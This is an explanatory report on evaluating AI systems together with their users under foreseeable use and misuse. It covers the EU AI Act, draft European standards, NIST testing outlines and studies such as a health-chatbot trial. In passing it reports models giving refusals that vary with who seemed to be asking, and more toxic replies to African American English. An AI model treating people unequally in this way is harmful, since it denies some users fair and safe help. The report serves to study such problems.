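# Evaluating human-AI interaction under foreseeable use: what a standard would need to cover

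## What is foreseeable use, and why test people and AI together?

Foreseeable use of an AI system is the use its provider designs and presents it for, plus the misuse that could be expected from predictable human behaviour. Evaluating a system under foreseeable use means studying people and the system together, including what people ask, what they leave out, how they read the answer and what they do next. Most safety evaluation of AI instead relies on model-only tests, in which an evaluator gives a model fixed prompts and scores the answers, and no user takes part.

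Suppose, for example, that a health chatbot answers nearly every question correctly in a fixed test. One night a man with a severe headache uses it because he does not want to bother a doctor. He describes the pain but leaves out that it came on within seconds, the detail a doctor would most want to know. The chatbot lists some likely causes, most of them harmless, and adds that a sudden headache needs urgent care. He skims the list, takes it as reassurance and goes to bed. Every sentence he read may have been medically sound, and testing the model alone would not have revealed the problem.

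The man is imaginary, but researchers have observed much the same difficulty in real people. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them which conditions might be involved and what care to seek. Some used a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web searches and trusted health sites. When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was worse than the control group. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message gave only part of the necessary information. The models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to do better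 on medical benchmarks, but leave open whether users would benefit from that.

### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, defines both parts of foreseeable use in its list of definitions, which the European Commission publishes online as *Article 3*. A provider is the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market, and a deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its own work. Intended purpose is the use the provider has in mind, including the specific context and conditions, as described in its instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. Because advertising counts, a company cannot market a chatbot as a doctor and then declare in the small print that it is for entertainment.

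General-purpose chatbots make the definition harder to apply, because their providers advertise them for almost any use. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) quotes draft Commission guidelines under which such a system's intended purpose includes feasible and foreseeable high-risk uses unless the provider consistently excludes them. The same draft keeps foreseeable misuse as a separate category, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026).

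The Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". The definition does not refer to harm or to the user's intent.

Lawmakers took this idea from product safety. Electropedia's *reasonably foreseeable misuse* (2013), an entry in the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), reproduces a definition from the 1999 edition of Guide 51, which IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publish for people who write safety standards. Under that definition, the test is whether a use may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". The current edition, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), adds that this means the behaviour of all types of users, including children, elderly people and people with disabilities.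 KAN's *Reasonably foreseeable misuse*, a note from a German body concerned with workplace safety standards, explains that the term also appears in the EU's 2006 Machinery Directive. The AI Act adds interaction with other systems, which machine designers had less reason to consider.

Guide 51 also states that designers should take known, predictable behaviour into account, even when customers use the product wrongly. It ranks safe design first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users last, because people might not follow it. By that ranking, a line under the chat window advising users to consult a doctor is the weakest protection a health chatbot can have.

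### Two meanings of "misuse"

Much of the AI safety literature uses "misuse" more narrowly, to mean deliberate harm. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), which outlines a planned proposal for an international standard, explains misuse as use outside the intended usage "to deliberately cause harm". The US AI Safety Institute's *Guidelines* (2024) page describes draft advice on "misuse risk" that also concerns people who set out to do damage. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) classes a user who plans a biological attack under misuse, and a user who relies on an empathetic chatbot and delays seeing a professional under "unintended harm".

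Under the AI Act, the person who puts off seeing a professional may well be misusing the system, if the provider never meant it to replace one. The definition of misuse that a provider adopts therefore affects what it tests. A company could run a large programme of red teaming, in which testers attack the system, and truthfully report that it had tested for misuse in NIST's sense without ever considering the man with the headache. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that when safety evaluations do involve human subjects or longer conversations, they often take the form of red teaming that assumes malicious intent.

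Sources also disagree about whether malicious use counts as foreseeable misuse. In *Basic elements for a common understanding of use conditions in standards* (2021), a working group of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC tried to reconcile the various terms. In its account, foreseeable misuse may be intentional or unintentional, but the user acts lawfully and in good faith. The group calls bad-faith use "abuse" and says writers of product standards can normally ignore it, except in areas such as security. The AI Act has no good-faith condition. The table applies these distinctions to the health chatbot.

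| Kind of use | Example | Foreseeable? |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | A user asks what a common medicine is for | Yes |
| Honest mistake | A user leaves out a symptom or misreads the reply | Yes |
| Shortcut | A user sees the advice to call a doctor and ignores it to save time | Yes, if people commonly do this; some medical-device practice would exclude it |
| Repurposing | A clinic receptionist uses the chatbot to decide which callers get an appointment | Yes, if experience with similar products points to it |
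| Malice | A user asks for false symptoms that will get a prescription out of a doctor | Yes under the AI Act's wording, if ordinary users predictably try it; no under the CEN and CENELEC account |

Honest mistakes are hard to classify as either intended use or misuse. Someone who describes symptoms badly to a symptom checker is still using it for its intended purpose, but has departed from the instructions if they require users to list every symptom. The distinction makes no difference to an evaluator because both cases are foreseeable use, which is a good reason to treat the two categories together. Guide 51 notes that "reasonably foreseeable use" increasingly covers both. CEN and CENELEC let each standards committee decide whether to combine them.

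Whether shortcuts count as foreseeable use is more contested. Medical-device standards have a category of "abnormal use", and the consultancy Johner Institute gives intentional disregard of safety information as one of its examples, alongside sabotage. That would cover a hospital technician who switches off a respirator's alarms because they keep going off. But if most users of a chatbot scroll past its warnings, their behaviour is predictable, and excluding it would defeat the purpose of Guide 51's rule. How common a behaviour is seems a better test than whether it is intentional. This test also suggests treating a malicious request that any ill-disposed user might type as foreseeable, and leaving attacks that take specialist skill to security testing.

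### Testing, evaluation, verification and validation

Standards writers use the acronym TEVV for the ways of checking a system: testing, evaluation, verification and validation. People often use the four words interchangeably, but NIST tries to separate them in its outline. Evaluation is the broadest term and covers any documented method of determining whether, or how far, something meets a set of criteria. Testing is one such method, a strictly specified and repeatable procedure for measuring a characteristic, such as counting how many questions in a dataset a system answers in the expected way. Verification checks whether the developer built the system to its specification, while validation checks whether the result meets the requirements of "the specified application or intended use", which NIST quotes from ISO 9000, the vocabulary of quality management.

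For the health chatbot, verification might mean confirming that it reaches an agreed score on a question set and includes an emergency number in every reply about chest pain. Validation would mean finding out whether an adult with no medical training, alone at home, ends up seeking the right care. That requires first settling who the user is and where the conversation takes place. The same chatbot may work well for a nurse, who knows which symptoms matter, but fail the nurse's patients. NIST states that validation, unlike verification, requires a known use case and context and some insight into the user. This is difficult in practice, NIST adds, because a model's developer understands the model but is unlikely to know how resellers and end users will use it, while end users know their own circumstances but lack the developer's technical insight.

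Read strictly, however, the ISO phrase would let a provider validate a chatbot only for people who report every symptom and heed every warning. Guide 51 avoids this problem in product safety by requiring writers of standards to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. An AI standard that borrows its definition of validation from ISO 9000 would need to add the same requirement. The wording is not yet settled. At the end of July 2026, NIST had published only the outline of its TEVV proposal, and in August it asked for comments on how a separate NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), defines the same four terms.

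### The case against model-only tests

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) divides safety evaluation into three layers, each adding more context. In its example of misinformation, evaluators at the capability layer measure whether a system tends to produce false statements. At the human interaction layer, they study whether people are misled, which depends on the reader, the application, and whether the application labels synthetic content clearly. At the systemic impact layer, they study effects on public knowledge and trust in the media, which depend partly on institutions such as fact-checkers. The reasoning comes from safety engineering, which had found that checking components one by one does not establish the safety of a system in which software and people interact freely. Weidinger and colleagues surveyed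 the evaluations they knew of in October 2023 and found that most were at the capability layer. They considered capability evaluations critical but insufficient.

Ibrahim and colleagues make the more detailed case, focusing on "interaction harms", which build up as people use a system. Their first complaint is that most tests are static, meaning that they score single replies with no back-and-forth between user and model. A slightly biased reply about a job applicant may do little damage, but a recruiter who sees such replies every day may come to decide differently. Some behaviour also appears only later in a conversation, and they cite work in which models expressed human-like desires only after several turns. By their account, a study in which people rate single replies is still static, while an automated test with a realistic simulated user can count as interactive if someone has checked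 its findings against real users.

They also object that model-only tests assume a single "universal" user. Researchers or paid crowdworkers usually write the prompts, and other people write differently. Models also respond differently to different people. Ibrahim and colleagues point to studies in which models varied their refusals of dangerous requests depending on who seemed to be asking, and were more toxic towards African American English than towards Standard American English. An average score over uniform prompts hides these differences.

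The deepest objection concerns construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is said to measure. A medical exam is a reasonable measure of medical knowledge, but it does not measure whether a chatbot helps the public choose the right care, even if a provider offers the score as evidence that it does. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of manipulation. An evaluator can find manipulative language in a reply, but has to measure the person to learn whether it changed their decision. Their position paper does not test this claim. Bean and colleagues supply some of the missing evidence, at least for short conversations about health. In several of their comparisons, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about a topic while the people using it scored below 20%. Their experiment does not address harms that take months to develop.

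A pilot reported in NIST (2025) suggests that model-only tests can overstate a system's risk as well as understate it. Three applications went through both model testing, with fixed prompts, and field testing, with people doing realistic tasks. Annotators' labels contributed to risk scores with a maximum of 10, where higher is worse. A travel planner's score rose from 0.72 with fixed prompts to 3.06 with people, and that of an assistant for television viewers rose from 2.29 to 3.58. A meal planner's score fell from 6.30 to 3.56. One of its eight fixed prompts asked for hamburgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better", so its higher score in model testing may reflect the choice of prompts more than what its likely users would ask. These are example scores from a pilot with a handful of prompts, so the sizes of the gaps mean little.

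### What model-only tests can settle

Defenders of model-only tests can accept most of this. In January 2026 NIST published draft guidance on automated benchmarks, the most common kind of model-only test. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), says that these benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective, but recommends them particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. A provider can rerun the same questions after every change to a model and see immediately whether something has got worse, while studies with human participants are too slow to repeat that often.

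Bean and colleagues paid each participant in the health experiment £2.25, or roughly £2,900 in all. Even with the time of seven doctors and the recruitment platform's fees added, the cost was hardly prohibitive. The delay was a bigger problem, because they collected their data between August and October 2024 but didn't publish until February 2026, by which time newer models had overtaken all three that they tested. A regulator who required such a trial before every update would either halt the updates or get results about systems no longer in use.

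For some questions, testing with people would add nothing. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that static tests work well for toxic or illegal content, because the evaluator only has to classify the content. Similarly, if a chatbot gives the wrong emergency number in a static test, evaluators don't need a trial with frightened users to show that it failed. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that once an experiment with people has linked a pattern in a model's replies to a real effect on users, evaluators can look for that pattern with a cheap static test.

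The dispute is therefore mostly about which claims a given test can support. Guidance from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, lists human uplift studies alongside other kinds of evaluation. These studies measure how much better people can carry out a task with an AI system than without it. A provider who says that a chatbot helps people decide when to see a doctor is claiming uplift. Bean and colleagues tested that claim and found no uplift.

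## What do laws and standards already require?

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to assess foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. It does not require them to study real users, and it sets no limit on how often people may follow bad advice. The high-risk duties do not apply yet, and European standards bodies are still drafting most of the standards meant to specify how to meet them. In the United States, NIST has outlined a voluntary testing standard that prescribes no particular method.

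### When the high-risk rules apply

The EU AI Act classes some systems as high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that an outside body must assess under the EU laws listed in Annex I, which include those on medical devices. It classes others as high-risk because they are intended for uses listed in Annex III, in areas such as education, hiring and credit scoring.

The rules for Annex III uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the AI Omnibus, entered into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027. The rules for Annex I products now start on 2 August 2028, so a health chatbot that counts as a medical device and needs an outside assessment has until then to comply. Legislators blamed the delay partly on standards arriving late. They did not change the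 wording of Articles 9, 13 and 14, which contain the duties most relevant to foreseeable use.

A system already on the market when the rules start has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private recruiter's screening tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years, and its provider would have a reason to describe each update as minor.

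The Omnibus also requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where it will limit Articles 9 to 15 for Annex I products whose sector's law gives equal or better protection. Until it does, the provider of a medical chatbot cannot know how many of its duties will come from the AI Act and how many from medical-device law.

### Risk management and testing

Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, a provider must identify the known and foreseeable risks of a system's intended use, then estimate and evaluate the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse. It must also evaluate any further risks found through monitoring after release, and adopt measures to address the risks it has identified. The provider must repeat this process throughout the system's life.

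Article 9 probably requires providers to mitigate the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as evaluate them, although its drafting leaves some doubt. The evaluation step covers foreseeable misuse, but the step on adopting measures refers back only to the risks of intended use. On the narrowest reading, a provider could establish that people will treat its symptom checker as a doctor, write this down and do nothing about it. However, Article 9 later requires the provider to eliminate or reduce the risks it has identified and evaluated in any of these steps, as far as technically feasible. The European Commission's *Recital 65* page also supports the wider reading, since it describes mitigation as covering both intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. Recitals guide the interpretation of an EU law but create no duties of their own.

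Recital 65 also repeats Guide 51's phrase "readily predictable human behaviour" and ties it to the characteristics and use of the particular system. A provider that copied a generic list of misuses from another product would struggle to meet that description. The provider should also document and explain the measures it chooses and, when relevant, involve experts and outside stakeholders.

The same recital says providers should not have to train an AI system further to deal with foreseeable misuse, though it encourages them to consider it. This matters much more for a chatbot than for a conventional machine, because further training may be the most direct way to stop a chatbot from reassuring people who have described only some of their symptoms. The provider could instead make the interface ask follow-up questions, which would count as a design change and might work as well.

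Article 9 ranks measures much as Guide 51 does, with safe design first. Providers must judge the remaining risk acceptable, but the Act does not set an acceptable level. Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or adequate technical information. If a benefits office gives each caseworker three minutes to review an AI recommendation, the resulting errors may be predictable, but the provider can argue that it does not control the office's staffing.

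The rules on testing address foreseeable misuse the least. Article 9 requires providers to test a system before release, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they set beforehand. The thresholds must suit the intended purpose, and the tests must show that the system performs consistently for that purpose. Article 9 has no matching requirement for foreseeable misuse. The provider of a health chatbot could therefore set and meet a target of 90% correct answers on complete descriptions of symptoms without ever testing what happens when someone leaves out their worst symptom.

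The tests must also show that the system complies with the Act's other high-risk requirements, including human oversight, which expressly covers the risks of foreseeable misuse. A regulator could therefore insist on testing misuse, at least as far as oversight depends on it. Providers may also test in real-world conditions, an option the Omnibus has extended from Annex III uses to many Annex I products, but they do not have to, and nothing in Article 9 would oblige them to repeat the experiment by Bean and colleagues.

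A separate clause covers children, with a similar limitation. Providers must consider whether a system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups "in view of its intended purpose". If a provider designs a system for adults but teenagers predictably use it, the clause does little to protect them. The general duty to evaluate foreseeable misuse would still cover those teenagers, provided the company anticipated their use.

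### Instructions for use

The customer must receive some of this analysis. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions for a high-risk system must describe any known or foreseeable circumstance, in intended use or foreseeable misuse, that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. They must also state the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy and the human oversight measures. When appropriate, they must report how well the system performs for particular groups of people.

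This gives an auditor something concrete to check. If hospital staff routinely paste incomplete notes into a diagnostic system and the instructions do not mention the resulting risk, the provider has to explain whether it failed to foresee the behaviour or foresaw it and omitted the risk.

The accuracy requirement is harder to apply. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, the models scored far higher on their own than when people used them. A provider with similar results would prefer to publish the higher figure, and Article 13 does require the accuracy for which the system has been "tested and validated". But the figure must also be one that users can expect, and the provider must disclose foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Patients describing their symptoms badly seems clearly to be such a circumstance. A regulator could argue this, though it would be simpler if the Act specified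 whether accuracy means the model's or the user's.

Article 13 also addresses the instructions only to deployers. The Act's definition of a deployer, which CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* draft on logging reproduces, excludes anyone using a system for a "personal non-professional activity". A hospital that offers a chatbot to its patients is a deployer, but someone who uses the same chatbot at home to ask about a headache is not. The instructions must be comprehensible to the hospital, but Article 13 does not require the provider to check whether they are, or whether any of the information reaches the patient.

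### Human oversight and automation bias

The Act addresses over-reliance most directly in its rules on human oversight (European Commission, *Article 14*). High-risk systems must allow people to oversee them effectively. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to automatically rely or over-rely on the output.

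Article 14's awareness requirement is weak, because a radiologist may know about automation bias and still miss a tumour that the software missed. A provider could explain the bias in a training slide and claim to have met its duty, even if users accepted as many wrong recommendations as before. The article does not specify how to measure over-reliance or what rate of it is unacceptable.

A legal analysis, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. In the benefits office, for example, the provider can warn caseworkers against accepting recommendations too readily, but only their employer can give them longer to read the file. The analysis also questions how authorities could enforce a duty about awareness of the bias.

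The Omnibus has relaxed a related duty on all providers and deployers, who previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support its development, but they need not guarantee any specific level in any individual. An employer who runs a sensible training course will probably comply, even if its employees still don't notice when the system is wrong.

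The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. A deployer may act on an identification only after at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. An inspector can easily check whether two people signed, but it is harder to check whether the second looked at the photograph as carefully as the first.

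How strictly authorities should test human oversight remains open. The 2025 position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes a range of tests, from simple checklists to costly empirical studies of whether oversight works. A checklist might ask whether the system has an override button and whether the training covers automation bias. An empirical study might give overseers both correct and incorrect outputs and count the mistakes they catch.

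Article 14 gives some support to both the empirical approach and the checklist approach. It opens by requiring effective oversight, which is hard to verify without observing people at work. But its detailed list covers what people must be "enabled" to do, and a provider can point to a button or a manual as proof of that. The empirical approach is more appropriate where a person's review is the main protection against a serious error, because a button offers no protection if nobody presses it. For lower-risk uses, a checklist may be the only evaluation worth its cost.

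### Which systems are high-risk?

Articles 9, 13 and 14 apply only to high-risk systems, so a provider must first decide whether its system is high-risk. For a general-purpose product, the answer would depend on whether the provider consistently excludes foreseeable high-risk uses, because the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would otherwise count those uses as intended.

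Suppose a company sells an assistant "for every part of your business". Its terms of service forbid using the assistant for hiring decisions, but its website shows a manager using it to rank CVs. Under the draft, stating an exclusion is not enough if the product's overall presentation promotes the excluded use. The company would have to state the limit clearly and concretely, and repeat it consistently in its advertising, contracts and technical documents.

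The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026. According to Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. Even the final guidelines will not bind anyone, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. They will cover only classification, and the Commission plans separate guidelines on complying with the high-risk requirements.

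Under the draft, the Act's duty to evaluate foreseeable misuse has an awkward gap because it does not cover a system whose only high-risk uses are misuses. If the company removed the smiling manager and clearly and consistently excluded hiring, recruiters who kept ranking CVs with the assistant would be misusing it. But if the assistant had no other high-risk purpose, it would no longer be a high-risk system, and Article 9 would not require the company to assess misuse at all.

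Under the Act, a firm that makes a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose can legally become the system's provider and take on all of a provider's duties. The Omnibus requires the original developer to disclose known limitations and failure modes to that firm and give it access for testing. But this requirement does not apply if the developer clearly specified that others must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The recruitment firm could then have to carry out a full risk assessment of a model it did not build, with no right to the developer's help.

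### A ban based on foreseeable misuse

One rule on foreseeable misuse already applies to AI systems, whether or not they are high-risk. Since 2 December 2026, the Act, as amended by the Omnibus, has banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the law if its system is designed for this purpose, or if such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The safeguards must reliably prevent the output, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and the provider must correct misuse that people observe or report.

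Many of the users the legislators anticipated in this rule act in bad faith. The European working group that reserved "foreseeable misuse" for people acting lawfully would have called their conduct abuse, but the legislators expect providers to anticipate it. They also distinguish ordinary users from skilled attackers. The ban covers output that requires no significant technical modification of the system, and the recitals apply the same limit to foreseeable attempts to get around the safeguards. Rewording a refused request would plainly fall within the rule, but retraining the model to remove its safeguards probably would not.

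According to the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably" prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A provider would struggle to show this without trying the requests and workarounds that ordinary users would try. It can do most of this testing without human participants, because the content itself is harmful. The Act's firmest requirement on misuse therefore concerns a harm that model-only tests are good at finding, but even this requirement doesn't specify how rare the output must be.

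### The draft standards on risk management

Standards give providers a recognised way to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews each finished standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. If a standard left out tests with users, providers would in effect be free to skip them.

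One standard, EN 18286 on quality management, seems to have reached this stage. The regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert reports that it became applicable on 14 October 2026, after the Commission cited it. Quality management concerns how a provider organises and documents its work, so the standards on risk and human oversight are more relevant to foreseeable use.

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228, 2026) is the draft standard that corresponds to Article 9. The two bodies submitted it in May 2026 for enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment and vote. The draft has separate clauses on intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse, followed by clauses on identifying risk scenarios and estimating risk. Its testing chapter covers the test plan, real-world conditions, monitoring and reporting.

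The draft improves on the Act's definition of foreseeable misuse with two notes. One explains that foreseeable behaviour includes the behaviour of "all types of relevant users", and the other that misuse can be intentional or unintentional. A further note says that providers evaluate performance in the system's context of use, which makes it harder to rely entirely on a question set designed for another setting. In the introduction, the process of setting criteria for acceptable risk covers foreseeable misuse as well as intended purpose, whereas Article 9 links its test thresholds only to intended purpose.

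prEN 18228 requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. Two companies could therefore follow the standard, find the same rate of dangerous advice and reach opposite conclusions about whether to release their chatbots. The draft devotes about four pages to how a provider should set these criteria. Its clause on foreseeable misuse begins and ends on a single page. Length proves little about quality, but a page leaves limited room to explain how a provider should discover what its users will do.

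### The draft standards on oversight and logging

The committee has split its draft standard on logging, transparency and human oversight into separate parts. In December 2025, guidance from AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisor, described a single draft, prEN 18229-1, covering all three topics. By May 2026, the draft with that number covered only logging. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page lists transparency as Part 2, and human oversight is now Part 3. The May draft on risk management still refers to Part 1 by its old title.

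CEN sent the draft logging standard for enquiry on 28 May 2026. It would require systems to record events automatically so that providers can monitor those systems after release and deployers can follow their operation. How long the logs must be kept depends partly on whether a harm would be irreversible. The logs are meant to let an authority or provider reconstruct how the system was working and check whether it stayed within its intended purpose, which could reveal misuse that nobody had predicted.

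A log used to study over-reliance would also need to record what the person did with the output. The draft's opening examples of events concern the system and its data, such as changes in sensor readings, accuracy or security status, and none is a user accepting or overriding a recommendation. A provider that logged only such events could find out that its system had given 200 wrong recommendations, but not whether anyone had followed them.

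Part 3 is potentially the most important of these drafts for over-reliance. The contents list in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from Germany's national standards body, DIN, includes clauses called "Awareness of automation bias" and "Testing for automation bias". The second would go further than Article 14, which mentions only awareness. How much further depends on what counts as a test, since the heading would fit both a questionnaire asking whether staff have heard of automation bias and an experiment measuring how often they accept wrong outputs. The two clauses share one page with the start of the next topic, while the rules for reviewing biometric identifications span three pages.

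Other headings cover matters that an evaluation of real oversight would have to consider, including reaction times, overload and training material. The draft also separates retrospective review from alerts and continuous monitoring, which is useful because these tasks place different demands on people. Someone responding to an alarm, for example, may have only seconds to act, much less time than someone reviewing yesterday's decisions.

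DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026 and accepted comments until 7 October. Anyone can read the contents list, but the full draft costs at least €105.20. That price is trivial for a large provider but a minor annoyance for a patients' group that wants to know how the standard would protect patients.

### A shortened procedure

Comments on these drafts may have little immediate effect. CEN and CENELEC announced in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that they would skip the usual formal vote on AI standards that do well at enquiry. They would keep the comments for the next version, which the committee would start preparing immediately after publication. If a hospital pointed out during the enquiry that the misuse clause gave no method for finding out what nurses actually do, the first edition could still appear without such a method.

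CEN-CENELEC describes the measure as exceptional and temporary. The law firm CMS reports that several members of the technical committee warned it could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. Supporters can reasonably reply that the enquiry remains open to everyone and that an imperfect standard is more useful to providers than none, because late standards have already helped to delay the law. But the first edition may become the accepted way to comply, and providers who build their procedures around it will have good reason to resist a stricter second edition.

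The timetable leaves little room for another delay. The catalogue entry for CEN's logging draft lists a publication date of 30 May 2027, about six months before the Annex III rules start. The Commission then has to review the standard, and providers have to apply it. For the interim, AESIA has offered practical recommendations on human oversight, which it plans to revise as the standards and the Commission's guidelines develop.

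### Voluntary standards in the United States

NIST's zero draft is intended as a starting text for standards bodies, and NIST itself does not regulate AI. By the end of July 2026, NIST had published only an outline of the draft, which sets out common terms and concepts for TEVV but does not prescribe methods.

A standard can reasonably leave the method open, because a television assistant and a system for prioritising ambulance calls need different tests, and a standard that named today's preferred benchmark could be out of date before anyone adopted it. But providers can then follow the same standard and produce results that nobody can compare. One might validate its health chatbot with exam questions, another with several hundred patients. Testing with patients fits NIST's conditions for validation better, but those conditions do not rule out the exam.

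The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, a professional body for people who study how humans work with machines, has proposed a standard called HAISTE. As long as HAISTE remains a proposal, a regulator cannot treat it as an accepted benchmark, and a provider cannot claim to comply with it.

The table compares the AI Act's high-risk rules with the two most relevant European drafts and NIST's outline. For the European drafts, "no separate clause" means the contents list has no heading on the subject.

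| | AI Act | prEN 18228, risk management | prEN 18229-3, human oversight | NIST outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Consider deployers' expected knowledge and training; consider children and vulnerable groups in view of the intended purpose | Foreseeable behaviour includes that of all relevant users | Clauses on the people designated to oversee the system | Validation needs some insight into the user |
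| Scenarios | Consider the presumable context of use; no set of scenarios required | Clause on identifying risk scenarios | Clause on identifying risk scenarios | Validation needs a known use case and context |
| Misuse | Evaluate the risks and disclose them in the instructions | Separate clause; may be intentional or unintentional | No separate clause | Explained as deliberate harm |
| Over-reliance | Enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias | No separate clause | Clauses on awareness of automation bias and testing for it | No requirement yet |
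| Methods | Tests before release; real-world testing optional | Clauses on test plans, real-world testing and reporting | Testing clause, with no method named in its heading | None prescribed |
| Pass criteria | Metrics and thresholds defined in advance for the intended purpose; no values given | Provider sets objective criteria; no acceptable levels given | Clause on limits to residual risk where deployers carry out oversight | No requirement yet |

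## How can the interactions to be tested be specified?

An evaluator can specify an interaction by writing down who uses the system, for what purpose and in what circumstances, and which results will count as success or harm. Changing one of these details can change a safety score even if the system stays the same. There are too many combinations to test them all, so evaluators have to choose which to test and should record which they left out.

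Ergonomists worked on this problem long before chatbots. ISO 9241-11, the international standard that defines usability, uses the term "context of use" for the combination of users, goals and tasks, resources, and environment. *AI Use Taxonomy* (Theofanos, Choong and Jensen, 2024), a NIST publication, applies the term to AI. ISO 9241-11 defines a goal as an intended outcome and a task as a set of activities done to achieve it. For a parent with a feverish child, the goal is to keep the child safe, and asking a chatbot is one way of pursuing it. A test that checks only whether the chatbot answered the question covers the task but not whether the answer helped the parent keep the child safe.

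A specification for conversational AI should cover the user group, goal, prior knowledge, mode of interaction, number of turns and sessions, interface, system version, setting, people affected, and the outcomes that count as success or harm. No standard prescribes exactly this list, which combines ISO's context of use with distinctions that researchers have since drawn for AI.

### Users and their knowledge

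The choice of user group can change a safety score even when the system gives the same answers. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro questions about health and money that almost anyone might ask. Another AI model scored the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for a user with a particular profile. For a generic user, the answers scored about 5, or "safe". For a highly vulnerable user, who might be in debt, isolated and chronically ill, the same answers scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe".

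The size of that drop is uncertain because Kempermann and colleagues did not formally check the AI judge against human experts, and a judge given details of someone's debts and illnesses may be more likely to flag danger. But a drop is plausible. For example, advice to drink plenty of fluids suits most adults with a fever but could harm someone whose doctor has restricted fluids because of heart failure.

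To test whether users' own disclosures would be enough, Kempermann and colleagues added up to five personal facts to each question. They chose either the facts users said they would be most likely to disclose or those professionals considered most relevant to safety, but neither set fully closed the gap. An evaluator who wants to know whether advice is safe for a vulnerable person has to give the judge that person's circumstances, because the conversation may not reveal them.

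The specification needs a separate entry for users' prior knowledge, because people in the same group can know different things. If two parents ask the same question about a fever, one who has nursed three children through fevers is more likely to notice a bad answer than one who has nursed none. The entry should also cover knowledge of AI, since someone who has caught a chatbot inventing facts may check the dose it gives against the packet.

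### Goals and modes of interaction

Ibrahim and colleagues classify harmful use by the user's objective and by who is affected. Besides deliberate misuse and harm to the users themselves, they include harm that a user unintentionally does to someone else, as when a recruiter trusts a biased model and rejects a good candidate. A recruiter satisfaction survey would miss this harm because the candidate never used the system. A specification therefore has to name the people affected as well as the users.

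Ibrahim and colleagues also distinguish five modes of interaction:

- **Collaborative:** the person and the model work on the same thing together, such as a report that both revise.
- **Directive:** the person hands over a task for the model to complete.
- **Assistive:** the person stays in charge and the model offers support.
- **Cooperative:** each makes a separate contribution to a shared goal.
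- **Explorative:** the person has no specific task, as in casual conversation.

The mode determines what an evaluator can assess. If a parent asks a health chatbot for a complete schedule of medicines, the evaluator can check the schedule. If the parent wants help deciding whether to go to hospital, the evaluator needs to see what the parent decides. If the parent is anxious and just wants to talk, there is no correct answer to check, but a questionnaire could measure whether the conversation left the parent calmer.

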